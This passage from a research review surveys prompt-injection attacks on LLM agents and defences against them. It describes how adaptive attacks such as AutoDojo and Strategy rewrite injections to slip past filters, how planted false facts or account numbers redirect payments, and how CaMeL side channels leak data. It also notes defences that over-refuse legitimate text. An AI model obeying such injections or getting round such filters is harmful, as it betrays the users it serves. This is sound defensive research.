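| Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
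| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks gave the worse result in three of the four setups, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. The largest is eight tasks, and a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten if the two copies were equally vulnerable and all the results were independent. The study shows that a higher ASR during red-teaming doesn't guarantee a better-protected model, but it doesn't establish that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

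The team thinks this happened because both programs kept reusing a few strategies. Training rewards an attacking model for any success, so once the model finds a strategy that works, little pushes it to try others. Developers can add a reward for variety, but *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), the paper that introduced RL-Hammer, describes how attacking models can earn that reward by changing the wording or adding irrelevant text while using the same strategy. A model trained on thousands of these variants may learn to resist only that strategy.

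To measure variety of strategy instead of wording, the PIPETTE team proceeded as follows:

1. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A statistical method called dictionary learning reduces thousands of descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies.
3. Another language model rates how fully those strategies explain an attack from outside the collection, on a scale from 0 to 1.

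On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE's own attacker earns an extra reward for successes that the known strategies don't explain:

extra reward = success (0 or 1) × (1 − explanation score)

PIPETTE's attack collection reached about 0.60. After training with rewards on these attacks, Qwen3-4B had a worst-case attack success rate (ASR) of 20% (8 of 40). Training on PIPETTE's attacks gave the lowest worst-case ASR in all four setups.

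This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and the team acknowledges that the programs sampled attacks differently. Nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgement. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo and shares many of its tools, so the test was less unfamiliar than an unrelated benchmark would have been.

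Training Llama 3.1 8B by imitation on the RL-Hammer or PISmith attacks cut its benign utility from 40% to about 16%. These results need particular caution because a model that completes so few tasks has fewer opportunities to be hijacked.

### When the score itself rewards the wrong behaviour

New test attacks can't reveal every kind of overfitting. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to translate all of a florist's newsletter, which includes a sentence asking AI assistants to praise tulips. The assistant might obey the sentence, translate it with the rest, or leave it out. The last two count as equally secure under attack success rate (ASR), although leaving the sentence out spoils the translation. A developer can therefore lower ASR as much by training a model to delete such text as by training it to handle the text correctly. More varied injections wouldn't expose this, because the model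 could delete those too.

In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SecFid to tell these behaviours apart. They inserted questions into documents so that each behaviour would produce a different output. In one case, the user wants a list of the universities in a text, and the inserted question asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has executed the injection, one that adds Stanford to the list has processed the question as data, and one that does neither has ignored the question. The benchmark has 1,168 such cases, covering translation, editing, listing and counting.

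The team defines two scores:

security = 1 − share executed

fidelity = 1 − share ignored

None of the 48 tested combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings scored highly on both. The table shows some of the results. SecAlign here is the Meta SecAlign model, and DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt. The rows may not add up to 100% because a model can both execute and process the same question, or do neither.

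| Model | Executed | Ignored | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| With SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| With DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| With SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens have almost equal attack success rates on the smaller model, but DefensiveTokens makes the model ignore twice as much of the text. Among the cases where the undefended model had executed the injection, SecAlign led to correct processing in 54.0% and DefensiveTokens in 26.8%.

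The fidelity score also has a weakness, because it counts every output that doesn't ignore the question, including some in which the model does what the attacker wants and neglects the user's task. The undefended 70B model therefore gets the highest fidelity, 96.5%, while processing only 57.1% of the questions correctly. SecAlign lowers the model's fidelity to 71.0% but raises correct processing by 13 points. SecAlign does make the model ignore much more text, so there is a real trade-off, but the fidelity score exaggerates it.

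The same ambiguity affects agents. Hermon and colleagues adapted 252 cases from InjecAgent, on which GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all had perfect security (an ASR of zero). But the models' fidelity was 67.1%, 72.6% and 53.2% respectively, so they differed considerably in how much of the data they used, which ASR does not show.

How much deletion is acceptable depends on what the assistant does. Hermon and colleagues express this as a rule for suspicious text. If the text has probability α of being harmful, the system should remove it when

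α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

Here C_fid measures how bad it is to lose harmless text, and C_sec how bad a successful attack is. If sending out Maria's bank statements would be 99 times as bad as losing a sentence from an email, her assistant should remove anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. For a translation program with no tools, losing a sentence might be four times as bad as obeying an injection. The threshold would then be 80%, so a defence with one fixed setting can't suit both.

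Hermon and colleagues also showed that changing the training target can recover much of the lost text. They trained the smaller SecAlign model further to prefer processing an injection over ignoring it, and ignoring it over executing it. The training covered translation, listing and counting, but not editing. On the editing cases, the share of inserted questions the model ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share it executed stayed around 1%. The improvement therefore carried over to a task the model had not trained on, although the inserted questions were of the same kind as in training. The attacks were also static, so it remains unknown whether learning to keep suspicious text makes a model easier for an adaptive attacker to hijack.

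## PIArena: one platform for many defences and benchmarks

It took a purpose-built experiment to show that Fomin's detectors did much worse on datasets missing from their training. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform meant to make such checks routine. A researcher connects a defence to the platform once and can then run it against several attacks on 13 collections of tasks. Geng and colleagues tested eight published defences this way, and none kept both a low attack success rate and full utility across all the tasks and attacks.

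### How the platform works

PIArena has four modules, for benchmarks, attacks, defences and evaluation. Suppose Maria asks which day the florist is closed and gives her assistant the florist's newsletter:

1. The benchmark module supplies Maria's question, the newsletter and the attacker's task, such as recommending a certain brand of vase.
2. The attack module turns the attacker's task into an injection and inserts it at the start, middle or end of the newsletter.
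3. The defence module receives the question and the altered newsletter. A filter cleans the newsletter before the model reads it, a detector may refuse to answer, and a trained defence replaces the model itself.
4. The evaluator checks whether the response answers Maria's question and whether it recommends the vase.

Every case uses the same format, with fields for the user's instruction, the accompanying text, the attacker's task, an answer to each task and a category. New datasets, attacks and defences only have to fit this format. According to PIArena's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide in the project's code repository, a researcher can also save the injected texts from one run and reuse them to test other defences against identical attacks.

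The 1,700 cases cover question answering, information extraction, summarising, answering from search results and writing code. The longest texts are on average 28 times as long as the shortest. The injected tasks are to pass on a phishing link, promote a product, claim that the user's subscription has expired, or fake a system failure, whereas the task in older benchmarks was often to print a fixed word or name the longest river in the world. GPT-5 wrote each of PIArena's injected tasks to suit the text around it.

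PIArena users still choose the model, the attack, the defence's settings and the judge, so two teams could both report results "on PIArena" that share little beyond the questions. RobustBench's organisers instead run one fixed attack on every entry.

### Eight defences on thirteen tasks

Four of the eight defences are meant to let the model finish the user's task safely. PromptArmor and DataFilter remove suspected injections from the text. PISanitizer prompts a model to follow any instruction it finds, then deletes the words that draw the model's attention. SecAlign++ is the training method behind Meta SecAlign. The other four, Data Sentinel, PromptGuard, Attention Tracker and PIGuard, are detectors.

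Geng and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and two fixed attacks. The Direct attack inserts the attacker's task unchanged, while the Combined attack adds several well-known tricks to it. The table shows three of the defences on five of the tasks. Each cell gives utility without an attack, then ASR under the Combined attack, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | No defence | Data Sentinel | PromptGuard | SecAlign++ |
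|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about short passages (SQuAD v2) | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.15 | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.84 / 0.01 |
| Answers from search results (MS MARCO) | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.51 / 0.04 | 0.91 / 0.03 |
| Summaries of long reports (GovReport) | 0.24 / 0.89 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.83 | 0.22 / 0.06 |
| Finding a passage in a long text | 1.00 / 0.59 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.03 |
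| Completing code | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.33 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.38 | 0.22 / 0.11 |

(Utility for the summaries measures overlap with a reference summary, so 0.24 is not as bad as it looks.)

PromptGuard stopped every Combined attack on short passages but had no effect when the model had to find a passage in a long text. A detector that read only the beginning of each document would produce this pattern. Data Sentinel barely affected clean short passages but rejected so many clean long texts that the model became useless on them. SecAlign++ kept ASR low on all five tasks but reduced the model's score on code by nearly two-thirds. Someone who tested only on SQuAD would have good reason to choose PromptGuard, but would get almost no protection for long reports.

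The results for DataFilter are closer to a test of benchmark overfitting. On SEP, an older benchmark of simple injected questions, it cut ASR from 72% to 1%. On SQuAD, the Direct attack succeeded 86% of the time without a defence and 74% with DataFilter. The undefended model was highly vulnerable in both tests, so harder attacks can't explain much of the difference. PISanitizer's ASR on the same two tests was 3% and 4%. DataFilter also did much better on SQuAD against the Combined attack, with an ASR of 24%, although that attack is stronger against the undefended model. DataFilter apparently depends on the attack using familiar tricks. Confirming this would require retraining it on different data, which Geng and colleagues didn't do.

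The paper's text gives DataFilter's average ASR as 52% and 51%, but those are its utility scores. The correct figures, 22% and 37%, are in the tables, which are the safer source for quoting these results.

The utility scores also have a weakness. On the short tasks, a language model judges whether the response completes the user's task, but it is prompted not to consider whether the response is correct. This helps explain how a small model could score a perfect 1.00 on SQuAD. If a filter deleted the florist's closing day and the assistant confidently guessed another, the judge could still count the task as completed.

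### An attack that reacts to the defence

PIArena also comes with an adaptive attack, called Strategy. An attacking model first rewrites the injection in ten styles that make it look like a plausible part of the text. If every version fails, it revises them according to what went wrong. An injection that the defence detected or removed becomes less conspicuous, and one that reached the model but had no effect becomes more insistent. The attacker sees the defence's responses but needs no access to the model's internals. These are the averages over all 13 tasks:

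| Defence | Utility, no attack | ASR, Combined | ASR, Direct | ASR, Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 4% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 50% | 92% |
| Data Sentinel | 55% | 12% | 26% | 45% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 30% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
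| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 27% | 79% |

PISanitizer appears to work very well until the attacker adapts. All five PIArena authors also helped develop PISanitizer, so they deserve some credit for publishing the 86% result. Attention Tracker achieves near-perfect security by rejecting almost everything, including clean text.

The attack takes only about eight seconds per case. On one set of questions, it needed between one and two rounds on average against most defences and 4.6 against SecAlign++.

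Geng and colleagues also adapted two older search programs, PAIR and TAP, from jailbreaking. Both had an ASR of 5% against PISanitizer on SQuAD, where Strategy reached 85%. A team that tested PISanitizer with only PAIR and TAP could therefore have truthfully claimed that the defence withstood two adaptive attacks.

Strategy isn't always the strongest attack either. Geng and colleagues claim that it outperforms attacks that use the model's gradients, but in their own test on news summaries, a gradient attack called GCG succeeded 86% of the time against SecAlign++, compared with 44% for Strategy. The order was reversed against DataFilter, where GCG succeeded 4% of the time and Strategy 68%. Testing with either attack alone would have made one of the two defences look much safer than it was.

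In the paper's results for the Strategy attack, every defence with a reported score has a utility of exactly zero on all six long-text tasks, even where ASR was only 2%. These zeros look like missing measurements, but Geng and colleagues include them in the 45% average utility they report for SecAlign++ under the attack. Its average on the other seven tasks was 83%.

### When the attacker answers the user's own question

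All the attacks so far try to make the model do something that the user didn't ask for. Suppose Maria asks whether the florist is open on Sundays, and a rival has posted on a review page that the shop closed down last month. The assistant reads the page and tells her the shop has closed. The attack succeeds even though the page contains no instructions. The assistant did what Maria asked and used the text she wanted it to use.

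Geng and colleagues call this an injected task that aligns with the target task. They tested it on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, by planting false information among the passages the model had to consult. Without a defence, the model gave the attacker's answer 81% of the time. ASR was 82% with PromptArmor, 81% with PIGuard, 78% with DataFilter, 74% with PromptGuard and 67% with PISanitizer. SecAlign++ lowered it to 58% and Data Sentinel to 44%, but both also reduced utility on clean text. Attention Tracker had an ASR of 1% because it rejected almost every text.

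More training on injections seems unlikely to solve this problem, because detectors look for text that tries to command the model, and a false sentence about opening hours reads like a true one. *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark of detectors for web agents, supports this. Its detectors caught many attacks with explicit instructions but largely failed on attacks without them. Geng and colleagues suggest checking claims against trusted sources, which would help with the florist's opening hours but not with facts that appear in only one place.

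Whether this counts as prompt injection is debatable. Under the usual definition, the attacker has to make the model follow the attacker's instructions, and a lie isn't an instruction. A developer could fairly say that an injection detector isn't meant to catch lies. But Maria is misled either way, so a low ASR on ordinary injections doesn't mean the assistant is safe to use on untrusted pages.

### The review of 78 papers

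The same problem affects agents, because a false statement can lead them to take a wrong action. Maria might tell her assistant to pay the florist's invoice using the account number in the email. An attacker who gets a different number into the email can redirect the payment without persuading the agent to use a new tool or abandon its task.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI around tasks of this kind, as part of their review of 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defences. They judged that 34 of the 41 defences could not handle tasks in which the agent must decide what to do from what it reads. AgentPI has five types of attack:

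- making the agent use a different tool from the one the user named
- changing a value that the agent copies into a tool call, such as an account number
- inventing a fact so that the agent takes the wrong side of an "if" instruction
- corrupting a calculation or comparison
- abusing the user's permission to follow instructions in a file

Two of the eight defences tested, MELON and Progent, nearly eliminated the first and last types but did little against the other three, because a payment to the wrong account uses a permitted tool for a task the user requested. Progent is a system-level defence that checks tool calls against a set of permissions. The paper is inconsistent about how much the defences helped against these three types. One passage reports no significant improvement, while another appears to put ASR below 50% with defences and above 70% without, which would be a useful reduction.

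Wang and colleagues conclude that no tested defence combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency. They use "trustworthiness" to mean both security and explainability, which is the ability to show why the defence blocked something.

| Defence | Time compared with no defence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 94% | Little added security |
| Repeated prompt | 105% | Little added security |
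| Progent | 79% | Utility below 30%, with many early refusals |
| MELON | 192% | Slow, and weak against false facts |
| Task Shield, which checks each action against the user's request | 311% | Very slow |

Progent's speed is another misleading score, because an agent that gives up early finishes sooner. The conclusion is sound for the eight defences tested, but Wang and colleagues ran them on only one model, GPT-4o mini, and did not measure explainability. Their stronger claim, that no single approach can achieve all three goals, goes beyond this evidence.

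AgentPI and PIArena are useful for different comparisons. AgentPI tests harder decisions and measures the time and computation used, which PIArena's main tables leave out. PIArena covers many more kinds of text and adds an attacker who adapts.

### What has to match before two scores are comparable

A shared platform doesn't by itself make two results comparable. In the 2026 revision of *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues treat every score as the product of five choices:

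score = result for ⟨model, attack, defence, dataset, judge⟩

They consider two results directly comparable only if all five match, including their settings. The same detector with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 therefore counts as two different defences. Their platform, PromptSecurity, logs the prompts, responses, judge's decisions, settings, number of queries and time of each run. The time matters for commercial models, which may change later.

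PromptSecurity tests jailbreaks rather than prompt injection, but its results show how much the choice of judge can matter. Hong and colleagues tested 11 models with 20 attacks and nine defences, then had three automated judges score the outputs. RPO, one of the jailbreak defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, appeared helpful under some judges and harmful under others. A low ASR is also not always evidence of safety, because the model may have failed to understand a disguised request.

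PIArena's result file names include the dataset, model, attack, defence and random seed, but not the judge or the defence's settings. The program skips cases it has already scored, so a researcher who changed a detector's threshold but reused an earlier run's name could end up with old results attributed to the new setting.

Geng and colleagues ran all eight defences on their default settings. This stops evaluators from tuning their favourites, and many companies will use the defaults anyway. But a default threshold reflects how its developers weighed missed attacks against false alarms, perhaps for much shorter texts. PromptGuard might protect long reports if run on one section at a time. A fairer comparison of detectors would first set each threshold on separate clean texts so that every detector raised false alarms at the same rate, say 1%, then compare how many attacks they missed.

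SecAlign++ raises a different problem because it changes the model's weights. On AgentDojo, Geng and colleagues report 52% utility for an undefended GPT-4o agent and 19% with SecAlign++. GPT-4o's weights are not public, so the two figures almost certainly come from different models, and much of the 33-point gap may not be due to the defence. The main results could have the same problem if they compare Qwen3-4B with the released SecAlign++ models, which are versions of Llama.

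An outside test supports this suspicion. Penman (2026), in *Semantic Overlays*, compared the smaller Meta SecAlign model with Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was trained from. Under attack on two of PIArena's question sets, the defended model answered 76% of questions correctly and the undefended model 68%. On the same two sets, Geng and colleagues report that SecAlign++ scored lower than the undefended model under both fixed attacks, by about 4 and 14 points. Penman also scored the answers differently, so the choice of model may not fully explain the reversal.

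### Agents, and the risk of overfitting PIArena

In all 13 of PIArena's own collections, the assistant's task is to write an answer, so an attacker can make it mention a bad link but can't make it send Maria's bank statements. Geng and colleagues therefore also connected the eight defences to four agent benchmarks. The table gives utility, then ASR, for two of the filters on three of these benchmarks.

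| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% / 42% | 56% / 40% | 62% / 37% |
| PISanitizer | 63% / 7% | 43% / 7% | 61% / 38% |
| DataFilter | 68% / 8% | 25% / 3% | 6% / 27% |

DataFilter has the highest utility on AgentDojo but loses more than half of it on AgentDyn, where agents have to use helpful instructions they find during a task. PISanitizer works well on the first two benchmarks but has no effect on WASP, which tests agents that browse the web.

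These tests are easier than they sound, because PIArena used only the standard important-message attack on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. For WASP, it gave the model one saved page from each of 84 cases and judged the response, without running a live website. None of the eight defences is system-level, and a design like CaMeL, which controls the whole sequence of tool calls, would be awkward to fit into a module that receives one instruction and one text. PIArena is therefore much better suited to comparing filters, detectors and trained models than to comparing agent designs.

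PIArena's variety makes overfitting harder because a defence has to handle short answers, long reports and code. But its attackers have only four goals, and its ten rewriting styles are public. A developer could train a filter to delete advertisements, links, payment warnings and error messages. That filter might score very well on PIArena but fail against an attacker with a different goal. It could also delete a real payment warning from Maria's bank. PIArena's questions would be unlikely to reveal this mistake because they are mostly factual.

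Developers can also train on parts of the test by accident, because PIArena draws its texts from popular public datasets. Penman found some PIArena passages in his own training data. He checked whether this had helped, but attacks on those passages succeeded as often as attacks on the rest.

### Adoption since April 2026

Geng and colleagues released PIArena in April 2026 and published the paper that July in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology. *PISmith* (2026), which trains a model to write injections, uses PIArena's datasets and attacker tasks, but all of its authors also worked on PIArena.

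Penman's study from August is better evidence of outside use. His defence adds small trained components that mark untrusted text inside the model, where an attacker's words can't create or remove the mark. On two of PIArena's question sets, it cut ASR from 53% to 0.5%. Under the Strategy attack, it cut ASR from 97% to 10.8%.

Penman compares his results with those of PIArena's eight defences and reports a lower ASR than any of them that still lets the model answer. The comparison is approximate because he used a newer and larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, and scored the fixed attacks with rules, such as whether a phishing link appears in the output, instead of PIArena's judge. He also acknowledges that SecAlign++ had a lower ASR than his defence under Strategy when PIArena's judge did the scoring.

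Penman's tests included two simple baseline defences that are not among PIArena's eight. On SQuAD, repeating the user's prompt lowered ASR only from 97.5% to 95%, but Spotlighting lowered it to 48%. PIArena also leaves out the Sanitizer, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues proposed as a common baseline. Adding all three would show how much the more complicated defences gain over a change of prompt.

Other researchers continue to use different tests. He et al. took their static attacks from AgentDojo in June. *pikit* (2026), a toolkit from September, has its own attacks and defences and tests them on a coding agent. Its comparison uses the nine combinations of attack and entry point that worked best in an initial screening, with 35 attacker tasks for each. Choosing the most successful combinations makes sense for finding serious weaknesses, but it means *pikit*'s scores can't be compared with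 PIArena's, which average over easy and difficult cases.

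## AutoDojo and other attempts to standardise the adaptive attacker

Adaptive attacks are hard to use as a common test because the result depends on who designs the attack and how long they keep trying. AutoAttack avoided this problem for images by standardising the search procedure instead of the altered images. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach with agents, using a language model to keep rewriting an injection until it works against whatever defence the agent has.

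*Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* (2026) came out in June. The first version covered nine defences and five target models on AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites. A later revision covers ten defences, including CaMeL, and adds three suites from AgentDyn.

### How AutoDojo revises an injection

AutoDojo's attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses or what the user will ask. Suppose the attacker has tampered with a bill that an assistant will read, hoping to redirect a payment. The attacker can't watch the agent reason or see a detector's score, but can count the payments that arrive. AutoDojo gives its attacker only this kind of information:

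1. The program tries several existing injections on the defended agent. It ranks them by the number of user tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best and suggests why they worked or failed and what kind of defence may be active.
3. The model writes one new injection by revising a leading entry, combining two, or trying another style.
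4. The program tries the new injection on every user task that involves the tampered text, and adds the result to the ranking.
5. After six rounds, the program keeps the best of the new injections.

Ma and colleagues left out the Workspace suite because the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases, which would have given the search little to learn from. The other three suites have 389 cases. These are the revised paper's results for GPT-4o-mini, where the standard attack is AgentDojo's important-message attack:

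| Defence | Benign utility | ASR, standard attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans the tool calls and has a model check departures from the plan | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
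| ROPE, which blocks sensitive values that come from untrusted text | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the standard attack. The attack success rate against ROPE, for example, was 6.4% with the standard attack and 4.4% with AutoDojo. Ma and colleagues explain that AutoDojo must return a new injection, even if an old one worked better. A real attacker would use the old one, so the higher figure is the better estimate of the risk.

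The ASR changed most with PIGuard, rising from zero to 28.0%. The first version of the paper says adaptation brought the ASR against a classifier of this kind back to near the undefended level. That is roughly true of Banking, where AutoDojo succeeded 56.3% of the time with PIGuard and 67.4% without it. Across all three suites, though, PIGuard still cut the ASR by about half.

Banking is easier to attack than Travel, partly because the attacker usually wants a payment and the user's task often needs the payment tool anyway. Many of the attacker's goals in Travel require a chain of unrelated tools. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini at least attempted the attacker's action in 84% of Banking cases and 52% of Travel cases.

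In one Banking case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard removed most of the standard injection because it read like a command. AutoDojo's version looked like an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account as the payee, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid. The injection also replaced the real bill, a fault in AgentDojo that Bhagwatkar and colleagues corrected in AgentDojo-Revised. An agent that could see both sets of payment details might have been harder to fool.

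### Tasks that leave the action open

Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside text. If Maria tells her assistant to send the florist €40 and gives the account number, she has specified everything. If she tells it to pay the invoice in the florist's email, she has chosen the action, but the amount and account come from the email. If she tells it to do whatever the florist's email asks, the action comes from the email too.

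The table shows AutoDojo's ASR against GPT-4o-mini for each type of task.

| Defence | Everything specified | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |

Open-action tasks are hard for filters because the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the text. A filter that removes every instruction also removes the florist's legitimate requests. The attacker can present the malicious action as one more item on the list, without any wording that sounds like an attempt to override Maria. Because she never said what she wanted done, the defence can make little use of her request to tell the malicious item from the legitimate ones.

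The first version of the paper gave PIGuard's ASR on these tasks as 64%, and the revision gives 54.2%. The overall figure of 28.0% didn't change, so Ma and colleagues probably reclassified some tasks. The percentages in the first version are consistent with 42 cases, while the revision has only 24, from four user tasks. Thirteen successes in 24 cases would give a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 72% even if the cases were independent.

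The general pattern has more support than either figure, because it appears with most filters, without them, and in two of the three AgentDyn suites. The exception is Daily Life, where the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent was highly vulnerable on every type of task.

Progent and DRIFT largely avoid the problem. Ma and colleagues explain that for many open-action requests, these defences permit only tools that read data, so the agent can't make the attacker's payment. This also prevents it from making a legitimate payment on Maria's list. Progent's protection also varied by model. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, AutoDojo succeeded in five of the 24 open-action cases.

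### Results on newer models

With PIGuard in place, GPT-4o-mini was the most vulnerable of the five target models. AutoDojo's ASR on the other four ranged from 0.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 10.5% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Even without a defence, its ASR on Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 1.8%.

Ma and colleagues also tested PIGuard on a stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With PIGuard in place, the standard attack never succeeded, while AutoDojo succeeded 8.2% of the time. Even without PIGuard, the standard attack had succeeded less than 8.2% of the time. PIGuard also lowered benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, so the agent failed 20 more of the 57 user tasks. On this model, PIGuard therefore sacrifices much of the agent's utility to stop an attack that seldom worked, and still leaves it exposed to an adaptive one.

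### How repeatable the attack is

A common test should give similar results when somebody else runs it. Ma and colleagues varied AutoDojo's settings against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, where the usual result is 28.0%:

| Change | ASR |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash writes the injections | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro writes the injections | 24.9% |
| Two rounds instead of six | 26.0% |
| Twelve rounds instead of six | 30.8% |
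| The attacker also sees PIGuard's scores and why each attempt failed | 23.4% |

The results are close, which suggests that the test could remain useful after the withdrawal of Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Ma and colleagues report single runs without confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much of the variation is due to chance.

The last row suggests that the search missed stronger attacks. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so having it shouldn't weaken the best possible attack. Ma and colleagues think the model's injections were geared towards getting past the filter, which made the agent less likely to obey them. Athalye and colleagues had treated a similar result as a warning sign in image research, where attackers who could see inside a model sometimes did worse than those who couldn't. AutoDojo's 28.0% is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve against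 PIGuard in these tests.

The result may not carry over fully to new requests, though, because AutoDojo appears to tune and score each injection on the same user tasks. The American and British institutes held back some tasks when they attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave better evidence that their attack would work on new requests.

Ma and colleagues also compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks, giving each the same number of agent runs. The best of the four succeeded 23.1% of the time against undefended GPT-4o-mini, less than half the rate of AgentDojo's fixed text, so adaptive attacks are not always stronger than fixed ones. These four attacks normally use larger budgets. When two of them, RL-Hammer and PISmith, had their usual amount of training, both improved against nearly every defence, although AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight of them.

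The package includes a library of finished injections for each model and defence. Using them takes less compute than running the search, but they are a static attack against any new defence, so researchers would have to rerun the search for each one. AutoDojo can also take new attacks as starting points, which should keep it current but will make old and new scores harder to compare.

### Training and testing against similar attackers

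He et al. used six existing adaptive attacks instead of building one standard attacker. When they retested older defences, switching from static to adaptive attacks raised the average worst-case attack success rate on Qwen3-4B from 21.7% to 41.8%. The increase was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5 points.

Their own defence, RETA, trains a model to check two things before it calls a tool: whether the latest tool output contains anything meant to redirect it, and whether its next action follows from the user's request alone. To produce training examples, He and colleagues first train an attacking model against the undefended agent. Like PIPETTE, this attacker earns an extra reward for strategies not already covered by earlier attacks. The defender then trains on the successful attacks, with separate rewards for resisting them, finishing the user's task and reasoning properly.

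RETA's average ASR, 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama 3.1 8B, understates the risk because an attacker can try all six attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest attack produced three of the seven successes, so all six together broke between three and seven of the 40 cases, or 7.5% to 17.5%. That is still a good result for cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

RETA's security came with some loss of utility. Under adaptive attack on Qwen3-4B, it completed 55.8% of user tasks, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign, whose average ASR was 12.5%. He and colleagues found that RETA sometimes rejected information that the user's task required. This is understandable given the second check, because when Maria asks her assistant to follow the florist's instructions, her request alone doesn't determine the right action. In other failures, the model identified the injection in its reasoning but still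 obeyed it.

RETA may also have learned to resist the kind of attacker used to test it. Its training attacker used reinforcement learning, as did the attackers in three of the six tests. The attackers in the other three used search, and one of these, based on the search by Nasr and colleagues, was the most successful against RETA.

In a pilot experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on attacks from RL-Hammer. ASR fell on the kinds of attack used in training but rose from 25.7% to 30.7% on a static attack outside the training set. RETA's more varied training was meant to prevent such narrow gains, and its static results on two other benchmarks were better than Meta SecAlign's. A stronger test would use an adaptive attack and tasks that RETA was not trained on.

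### How CaMeL and Progent restrict an agent

He et al. left out system-level defences, which limit what a fooled agent can do, because current benchmarks don't allow a fair comparison between them and trained models.

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to pay the florist's latest invoice:

1. The first model sees only Maria's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the account number and amount, and makes the payment.
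2. The second model reads the email and returns those two values. It can't call any tools.
3. CaMeL runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before the payment, CaMeL checks the values against a policy. The policy might forbid payments to an account number found only in an email, or require Maria's approval.

An instruction in the email to forward Maria's bank statements has no effect, because the program was complete before either model opened the email. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports the developers' own finding that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and that no attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded.

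The guarantee has several limits. A false account number can still reach the payment tool if the policy allows it, and Maria may approve a bad payment if the assistant asks her too often. CaMeL doesn't try to stop an injection that only makes a summary misleading. Its developers also demonstrated two side channels, which leak private information indirectly. In one, the attacker triggers an error and learns something from whether the program stops.

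In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL also cut GPT-4o-mini's benign utility from 66.7% to 26.3%. The highest ASR against CaMeL on any of the five models was 1.8%, with GPT-5.4-mini, and all of the successful attacks were in Travel. They may have targeted the wording of an answer, which CaMeL doesn't protect, but Ma and colleagues don't explain why they succeeded.

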